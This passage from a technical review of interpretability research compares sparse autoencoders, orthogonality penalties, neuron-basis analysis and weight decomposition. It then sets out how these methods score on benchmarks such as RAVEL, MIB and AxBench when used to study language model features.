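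Hedging can also make latents overlap. If two latents for perpendicular features each pick up the same missing feature at a quarter of the strength of their own, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.06. That is small, but about three times the typical magnitude for random directions in Gemma-2-2B. If they pick it up with opposite signs, the cosine is −0.06.

To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. The team therefore measured how much the old decoder directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, compared with a space spanned by random directions. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536. Trained latents concentrate where the activations vary most, so random directions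 are a lenient baseline and some of the remaining effect may not be hedging.

In one example, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was for "rel", the HTML attribute used in those links.

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, train nested groups of latents (the first 128, the first 512 and so on), and each group must reconstruct the activations alone. This discourages absorption, because a general latent in the first group can't leave gaps for specific latents outside the group to fill. But the first group is effectively a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption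 subtracts it, and in a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues made the two effects nearly cancel by giving the inner group a quarter of the weight in the loss. They also showed that one weight cannot always balance every feature.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If SAEs reliably found a network's features, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched latents between two runs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of latents were shared between two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, and 30 percent between two with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

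Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight. Many of these latents had clear meanings, so each run lacks interpretable latents that appear in another. For example, one unmatched latent activated on definite articles and similar words in legal text, and a description of it predicted its activity well.

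SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. But agreement alone does not show that the latents are correct, because two runs can both learn the absorbed solution when it has the lower loss.

Leask and colleagues found a related problem when they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents that were already there, while others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The meta-SAE results show that the larger SAE isn't a complete list of basic units either, because many of its latents are combinations.

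Ordered SAEs force the latents into a fixed order. On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues found that ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than Matryoshka SAEs did on roughly the first thousand latents, but less over the whole dictionary.

### Penalizing the closest pairs

Splitting, absorption and composition all bring decoder directions closer together. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore added a penalty on high cosines to the training loss. For each latent i, it finds the largest cosine with any other latent and squares it, then averages over all n latents:

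(1/n)·Σᵢ (maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

Comparing every pair would be too slow for 65,536 latents. At each training step, the method randomly divides them into eight groups of 8,192 and compares only latents in the same group, so each pair is compared about once every eight steps. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of latents. Computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about equally well.

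The penalty uses the largest signed cosine, so it does not affect directions that point away from each other. It would not penalize the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found among frequently active latents.

The team built OrtSAE on BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch, so that some inputs can use more than others. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 70 latents active on average, the penalty reduced absorption by 65 percent and composition by 15 percent. The results at layer 20 were:

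| SAE | Variance explained | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.4% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.095 |

The composition rate is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains with a quarter as many latents as there are directions, using about four at a time. A meta-SAE of this size could score about 0.25 even on unrelated directions by copying a quarter of them. The penalty removed more than half of the composition above that baseline at layer 20. But the penalty acts directly on the overlaps that this measure relies on, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, whether or not the new directions are closer to the network's features.

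The fall in absorption is better evidence, because the test compares latents with a probe for a known property. It does not show that orthogonality is needed, since Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption further without a penalty on angles. However, their reconstructions were less accurate, and Korznikov and colleagues estimate that they take about 50 percent more computation to train.

In one example, a BatchTopK latent that was active only on the word "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The BatchTopK latent had apparently absorbed the general feature. Nine percent of OrtSAE's latents had no BatchTopK latent with a cosine of 0.2 or more, while 1.5 percent of BatchTopK's latents had no such match in OrtSAE. The unmatched OrtSAE latents could be features that BatchTopK missed, or directions that the penalty pushed away from the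 correct ones.

The nearest-neighbour cosines are relevant to the earlier measurements of angles in language models. Random directions in a dictionary of this size would have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09, so OrtSAE removed nearly all the excess overlap while losing less than one percentage point of explained variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require the close neighbours found in an ordinary SAE.

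This doesn't prove that they were artefacts, because an SAE can also push apart the directions of features that really are close, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Suppose an SAE has learned the 60-degree pair correctly, and a penalty then forces the two decoder directions to be perpendicular. The best compromise moves each one 15 degrees outward. When only feature 1 is active, latent 1 alone still reconstructs 93 percent of the vector's squared length. Using both latents makes the reconstruction exact, but the L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.22 and latent 2 is active even though feature 2 is absent. The mistake would be hard to detect from explained variance.

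### Training a model around near-orthogonal latents

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, penalized every overlap, positive or negative:

λ·Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

To save time, they computed this sum on 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step. They fine-tuned a TopK SAE on math problems. The SAE had 65,536 latents, with 20 active at a time. They then froze its decoder, inserted the SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place.

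Their argument for a unique decomposition uses the coherence condition from the section on SAEs. With 20 active latents, the condition guarantees a unique code only if every pair of directions has an absolute cosine below 1/39 (about 0.026). Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.13, and the lowest possible for a dictionary of this size is 0.020, so the directions would have to be spread almost as evenly as is mathematically possible. A penalty on the sum of squares doesn't ensure this, because a single pair at or above the limit breaks the guarantee. Even when the condition holds, it applies only to the code for a given dictionary and doesn't imply that another training run would find the same dictionary. Comparing seeds could test that directly.

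The intervention results don't depend on that guarantee. Miller and colleagues found 12 latents that represented male first names. In 3,960 swaps across 30 word problems, they switched off the latent for the name in the problem and switched on another. The model used the new name in 60.1 percent of its answers without the penalty and 70.9 percent with the strongest penalty. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. It almost never kept the old name, with or without the penalty, so the improvement came entirely from inserting the new name more often.

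Latents interfere with each other when their directions aren't orthogonal. Adding α to one latent changes another's dot-product reading by α times the cosine between their directions. Reading latents with separate vectors can't fully prevent this in an overcomplete dictionary.

The language model adapted to the SAE, so the experiment shows that a model can work with nearly orthogonal latents, not that the original model's features were nearly orthogonal. The experiment also covered a narrow task. When the team trained on Wikipedia text instead, the model with the SAE had a prediction loss comparable to that of a model fine-tuned without one, but the text generated with the SAE was often factually wrong. The team suspects that ordinary text contains more concepts than the SAE has latents.

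### Orthogonality only across levels

The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), introduced in the section on SAEs, instead lets related directions overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* assigns each concept to a level in a hierarchy, such as "animal" at one level and "dog" and "cat" at the next. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever concepts i and j are on different levels. The directions for concepts on the same level can be at any angle to each other.

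MP-SAE doesn't enforce this rule on its dictionary. Its encoder selects directions one at a time, which only encourages the rule, because the remainder after each step is often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices as well as the latest one. Absorption can still occur. If the dictionary already contains a merged direction along f₁ + f₂, that direction has the largest dot product with the input f₁ + f₂, so the encoder selects it first, which leaves no remainder.

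The main test with known features used a tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The researchers varied the cosines between concepts on the same level. When these were low, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels separate but gave siblings negative cosines that the true directions did not have. MP-SAE recovered the angles both between and within levels when the overlap between siblings was low or moderate. With high overlap it became less accurate on both, and eventually it kept the levels separate by giving up accuracy on the angles between siblings.

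On four image models, with 25 times as many latents as dimensions, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. As on the handwritten digits, its latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those used together on an image overlapped less. On CLIP, most ordinary SAE latents responded almost entirely to either images or captions, whereas many MP-SAE latents responded to both. These results show that a dictionary can be useful without being close to orthogonal overall, but they don't establish which dictionary is right.

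SynthSAEBench, a much larger test with known features, was less favourable to MP-SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of its 16,384 features in trees up to three levels deep, in which a child is active only if its parent is and at most one sibling is active at a time. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. When they reduced the number of dimensions, which made features overlap more, the other SAEs explained less variance. MP-SAE explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well, which is evidence that it exploits the noise from overlapping features.

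The benchmark's directions are nearly perpendicular within and between levels, so they nearly satisfy MP-SAE's assumption. The poor result therefore suggests that success on a tree of 20 concepts does not carry over to thousands of overlapping features.

### When a penalty would help

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test an orthogonality penalty, and their benchmark would favour one. They generated random feature directions and then adjusted them to reduce overlap, so a penalty would push latents toward the correct geometry. Testing a penalty on this benchmark would show whether it undoes absorption, but could not show whether it harms features whose true directions are close.

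Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best on this benchmark. Their latents classified the true features with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with labels. The dictionary has only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so much of the remaining error may come from hedging, where a latent picks up part of a feature that has no latent of its own. A penalty on angles can do little about hedging, because there may be no second decoder direction for that latent to overlap with.

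The penalty should help most when the network stores features at right angles and the overlap in the sparse autoencoder comes from absorption or composition. It should do harm when related features overlap in the network itself, as words did in Prieto and colleagues' narrow autoencoders.

Orthogonality penalties have mixed effects on features that lie on a curve. At most four directions fit in a plane if no two can have a cosine above 0.1, so a strictly penalized SAE could not give each of 12 months on a circle its own latent. It could still represent every month exactly with two perpendicular pairs of opposite latents, whose values would act as coordinates. This would help a researcher looking for the circle but hinder one looking for a "December" latent.

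The tree of 20 concepts suggests a way to test these predictions at scale. Researchers could set the cosine similarity between sibling features in SynthSAEBench to values from 0 to perhaps 0.8, and train SAEs with increasingly strong orthogonality penalties at each value. They could then compare each decoder direction with its true feature to find where the penalty stops correcting the SAE's errors and starts introducing new ones.

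## Neurons as a ready-made basis

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are a ready-made set of units, unlike an SAE's dictionary, which depends on the SAE's width, loss and random seed. Neurons are orthogonal inside the MLP layer, but their outputs overlap in the residual stream. Researchers largely stopped using them as units of analysis because they seemed too hard to interpret, but several studies in 2026 disputed that they are.

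### Perpendicular axes, overlapping outputs

An MLP layer reads the activation vector x from the residual stream and adds a vector y back to it. Leaving out constant offsets,

h = σ(W_in x)

y = h₁o₁ + h₂o₂ + h₃o₃ + …

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, and oᵢ is the neuron's output vector, one column of the output matrix.

The neurons are the coordinate axes of h, so they are orthogonal by definition. They differ from other sets of orthogonal axes because, as noted earlier, rotating them changes what the layer computes. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, to (1.414, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call axes like these a privileged basis.

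Neurons' output vectors usually outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 768 residual-stream dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each of its four layers. Each layer has four output vectors per dimension, and the whole model has 12,288, or 16 per dimension. These vectors form an overcomplete dictionary, but they don't account for everything written to the residual stream, because the token embeddings and attention heads also write to it.

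Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 write along w₁ and w₂, the 60-degree pair. In the hidden layer, h = (2, 1), and a researcher can record both values exactly. In the residual stream, the neurons' outputs add up to 2w₁ + w₂, whose dot product with w₁ is 2.5 instead of 2, as in the first section. Recording the activations in the hidden layer avoids the interference that affects an SAE's encoder, but later layers receive only the sum.

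Most current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ:

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x)·(uᵢ·x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can add either a positive or a negative multiple of oᵢ. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. Each pole resembles a nonnegative SAE latent, and the two poles write in opposite directions.

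### Why researchers stopped studying neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, described the difficulty of understanding MLP layers as a major obstacle to progress.

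The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, so researchers turned to learned dictionaries with more directions than there are neurons. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible cause of it. Neurons can also be polysemantic because orthogonal features are rotated away from the neuron axes, as in the 45-degree example in the first section, or because the network represents features nonlinearly.

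### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They measured this preference as the difference between the two tokens' scores, kept the units with the largest estimated effects, and set all the others to their average values. A circuit's faithfulness is

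(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where m is the preference and "none" means that every unit has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, which should remove the preference.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output y instead of the neuron activations h. Switching to h made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Both sets of axes are perpendicular, so orthogonality can't explain the improvement. Arora and colleagues attribute it to the nonlinearity, which singles out the axes of h but not those of y.

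SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits until the team switched to RelP, a method of estimating each unit's effect that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved near-perfect scores on both tests, matching the sparsity of SAE circuits.

Subject–verb agreement is a narrow task, and the neurons in a small circuit could still have many other roles. A second experiment on Llama 3.1 8B examined what the neurons represent. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons encoded intermediate steps, such as identifying the state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

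### How many jobs a neuron has

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Earlier results suggested much less interpretability. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while an OpenAI project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

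Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons starting to respond to things related to what they already detect. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The superposition explanation predicts that neurons in smaller models would combine unrelated concepts, but they did not. The basic toy models of superposition could not have shown this behaviour, because their features were independent and none were more closely related than others.

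The 90 percent figure is a preliminary estimate from an informal essay, and it depends on how researchers count jobs. Counting weaker activations adds related topics, such as other voyages and steam engines for a Titanic neuron. A strict rater could also count "diy" and "do it yourself" as separate jobs, while a lenient one could define a single job broadly enough to cover almost anything. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and treats the number as a rough guide.

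The companion paper tests whether descriptions of neurons make accurate predictions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

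The team then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave it to another model, which had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- It predicted whether the neuron would activate strongly in a passage with 95 percent accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers switched the neuron off and supplied the predicted activations instead, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
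- It wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is the most convincing because its test requires a prediction for each token and checks the effect on the model. Telling a neuron's preferred text from random text is easier, since even a vague description can identify the topic. The simulations also covered only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the descriptions are less precise for weaker activations.

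Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to unrelated prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, adding "John" in both cases. Their *Part 2* describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A neuron's input weights can match many contexts, but its output always lies along one line.

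An output vector can still mix two concepts. A neuron that writes w₁ + w₂ adds both features of the 60-degree pair every time it is active. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. That figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's estimate, which counts neuron poles instead of individual cases and judges them largely by what activates them. For example, a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would not contribute both at once.

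### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. A post on the forum LessWrong by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and asked how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

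| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model needed about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, close to the 5,376 dimensions of its residual stream. The SAEs discussed earlier typically used only tens of latents per token, although they did not have to meet the same limit on the loss.

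Arora and colleagues' circuits needed only about 200 neurons because they had to preserve a preference between two verb forms, not every prediction the model makes, so both results can be right. Needing more neurons makes a complete explanation of a prediction longer, but it does not mean that each neuron has more functions, since a larger model may do more with each token.

The 2.9 percent result may also depend on the choice of model, according to the post. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of always keeping the whole shared expert, lowers this to 12 percent.

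The router can also make neurons look selective, because each expert processes only the tokens sent to it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. This suggests that much of the selectivity came from grouping the tokens. The post does not repeat this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

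### Compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026) proposes in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that well-trained transformers near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. A network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress its features anywhere.

Linsefors gives four reasons. The first is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Reading a feature from the residual stream already picks up some error, and mixing features together in the neurons would add more. The second is that the residual stream needs compression more. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, all 12,288 neurons write to the same 768 dimensions, while each layer's neurons have 3,072 axes of their own. The third is that correcting the errors would probably use more of the network's resources than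 it saved. The fourth comes from a weight-decomposition method described below.

A toy model that once seemed to be a counterexample now supports this position. It appeared to use 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, with lower error than it could achieve by computing only 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* shows that this advantage came from unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

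Language models also seem to know more facts than they have neurons. This could happen without superposition, because several neurons can encode one fact together, and different facts can reuse the same neurons in different combinations. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

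In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) share Linsefors's view of the residual stream but describe the neurons as polysemantic too. They point out that even perfectly understood units would have misleading connections. If one neuron writes along w₂ and a later one reads along w₁, the connection between them has strength 0.5, even if the later neuron is supposed to respond only to feature 1. Such connections may do little harm if the two units are never active on the same text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

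If Linsefors is right, an overcomplete dictionary makes sense for the residual stream but is harder to justify for the hidden layer, where Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs. The neuron axes there would already be the right units, and a larger dictionary could split them unnecessarily.

### Decomposing the weights

Attention layers have no neurons, and no nonlinearity that singles out individual coordinates of their queries, keys or values. Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights of both attention and MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues, many of them at Goodfire, call their version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum,

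W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads along v and writes along u, like a term of an SVD. But VPD does not require the vectors to be perpendicular and allows more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. An additional matrix holds the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the terms.

VPD replaces the orthogonality requirement with a test of which subcomponents the model needs. An auxiliary network gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at every token position. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent with importance 0 can therefore be set anywhere from fully off to fully on, in any combination with the others. VPD tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. Another penalty keeps the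 importances low, so that the model needs few subcomponents on each input.

The matrix that passes both features of the 60-degree pair through unchanged is the identity, which equals w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ. Its singular values are all equal, so SVD returns arbitrary perpendicular axes, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). With these axes, an input containing only feature 2 needs both SVD terms, whereas in the sum above it needs only w₂r₂ᵀ, because r₁ is perpendicular to w₂. VPD favours decompositions with few important subcomponents per input, so if the features usually occur separately, it favours w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ even though w₁ and w₂ are not orthogonal.

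Testing every combination also discourages splitting. If VPD divided one mechanism into several narrow subcomponents and marked only one as important, the others could still be on and make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

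In the main experiment, VPD decomposed the 24 weight matrices of the four-layer model into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position.

Linsefors's fourth reason is that the MLP layers had fewer alive subcomponents than neurons. The gap is large in layer 1, by Bushnaq and colleagues' numbering. Of that layer's 848 alive subcomponents, 386 were in the four attention matrices and 462 were in the MLP, which has 3,072 neurons. If the layer used superposition to perform more computations than it has neurons, we might expect more subcomponents than neurons.

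The count could be too low, though, because one subcomponent can combine several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network that implements 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and all eight circuits in a group can merge into one subcomponent. The penalty on importance alone does not favor separating them, so VPD could find only eight subcomponents even though the network uses superposition. The team saw signs of this merging in some decompositions and added a penalty on frequently used subcomponents to discourage it.

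VPD can also miss mechanisms entirely. When the model ran with only the subcomponents that had nonzero importance, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had originally reached after about 12 percent of its training. If the MLP in layer 1 has only a few hundred mechanisms for 3,072 neurons, it may have plenty of unused capacity. The absence of superposition there would then be weak evidence about models near full capacity, which Linsefors's claim is about.

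## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Several benchmarks run orthogonal and overcomplete methods on the same model and score them the same way. The top-scoring methods are often orthogonal, but they also learn from labels or experimental outcomes. The methods also differ in how many directions they provide and whether they choose different directions for each input, so we can't determine from the rankings alone whether orthogonality helps or hurts.

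### Changing a city's country but not its language

A language model that reads "Paris" can usually name the city's country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interpretability methods can change one such attribute without disturbing the others. It used interchange interventions on Llama 2 7B, copying part of the activation vector for one entity into the vector for another. The "cause" score is how often the target attribute took its new value, and the "isolation" score is how often the other attributes kept their old ones. The final score is the average of the two, as a percentage.

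PCA and the SAE found their directions without labels, and a classifier then selected the components or latents that predicted each attribute. Differential binary masking (DBM) selects coordinates of the activation vector, while DAS learns a rotated subspace. DBM and DAS both learn from the outcomes of swaps.

| Method | Directions | What it learns from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
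| Swapping the whole vector | All | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Orthogonal | Labels, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Overcomplete | Labels, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Orthogonal | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Orthogonal | Swap outcomes | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Orthogonal | Swap outcomes | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Orthogonal | Swap outcomes, including effects on other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

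An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, with perfect isolation and no effect on the target, so PCA and the SAE both did worse than leaving the model alone. The SAE scored eight or nine points higher than PCA, which could be due to its sparsity, its 16,384 latents for 4,096 dimensions, or its separate training set of Wikipedia sentences. The SAE was the only method that could not reconstruct the activations exactly, which may have lowered its score.

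Two comparisons in the table have fewer confounds. DBM and DAS are both orthogonal and learn from the same kind of data, so the gap of four to eight points between them comes mostly from letting DAS rotate the axes. Multi-task DAS has the same geometry as DAS, and its extra supervision adds another four to eight points. Extra supervision alone can therefore make about as much difference as replacing PCA with an SAE.

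All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The model itself may tie these attributes together, or the methods may have struggled because they all swap orthogonal subspaces, which can't cleanly separate directions 60 degrees apart. Repeating the swaps with separate reading vectors and feature directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

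### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* extends this kind of test to more tasks and models. It uses DBM to select from three sets of units: the activation vector's coordinates, its principal components and the latents of public SAEs. All three therefore get the same supervision for selection. The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies, averaged over layers, variables and two models (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B).

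| Method | City attributes | Science questions | Colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 65.0 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| DBM on coordinates | 58.7 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| DBM on principal components | 53.8 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| DBM on SAE latents | 55.8 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Swapping the whole vector | 48.2 | 55.3 | 57.0 |

Averaged across layers, PCA beats the SAEs by 11 points on the science questions but trails them by 9 on the colour questions, although both tasks are multiple choice and test the same two variables. *MIB* suggests that PCA may have had too little data on the colour task, which has only about 100 training examples, whereas the SAEs had already been trained on other text. At each method's best layer, PCA leads on the colour questions too, by 87.5 to 79.8.

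*MIB* concludes that SAE latents are no better than neurons for this purpose. "Neurons" here means coordinates of the activation vector, mostly in the residual stream, rather than the MLP neurons discussed in the previous section. The result is consistent with the evidence that single residual-stream coordinates lack clear meanings, because DBM can select many coordinates together.

Later entries have moved beyond linear methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this part of the benchmark from methods that use nonlinear functions. A nonlinear map can bend the activation space, so its success is weak evidence about the angles between feature directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own local directions. On the colour questions, this method beat SAEs by up to 15 points and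 nearly matched DBM on coordinates in Gemma. The leaderboard was still open to new entries when the shared task ended.

### Classifying text from activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE probes with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The standard methods used the activations directly and included logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, and small neural networks.

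To imitate a researcher choosing between methods, the team picked the method that did best on validation data for each of 113 datasets, then scored it on new data. An SAE probe did best in validation on 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average final score. They also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

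Logistic regression can use any direction in the activation space, so this comparison does not test orthogonality. PCA's components are orthogonal, but that does not restrict the classifier much, since it can combine them into any direction within their span.

In these experiments, increasing the number of latents in the SAE from about 16,000 to a million made little difference to the probes. Probes worked better when the SAE had more latents active at once and when the probe used more of them. This suggests that Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes lost accuracy mainly because a sparse description left out useful information.

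### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. The detection score is an AUC, so random guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model rated how well each response expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The combined steering score runs from 0 to 2.

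| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent selected with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent selected by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The PCA result is not evidence about orthogonality, because it used only one component and orthogonality is a relation between at least two. All the examples contained the concept, so centring could also have hidden it from PCA, as it can with contrast pairs. But adding examples without the concept made no significant difference.

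Using labels to select an SAE latent raised the SAE's detection score by 0.22 without changing the dictionary. Without labels, the SAE's score differed from PCA's by only 0.04. In this test, the choice of latent affected the score far more than the choice between an SAE and PCA.

Linear probes and difference-of-means vectors detected concepts equally well, but difference-of-means vectors scored more than twice as high for steering. Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern in Llama 2, as we would expect if a probe's weights are a vector for reading a feature rather than the feature's own direction.

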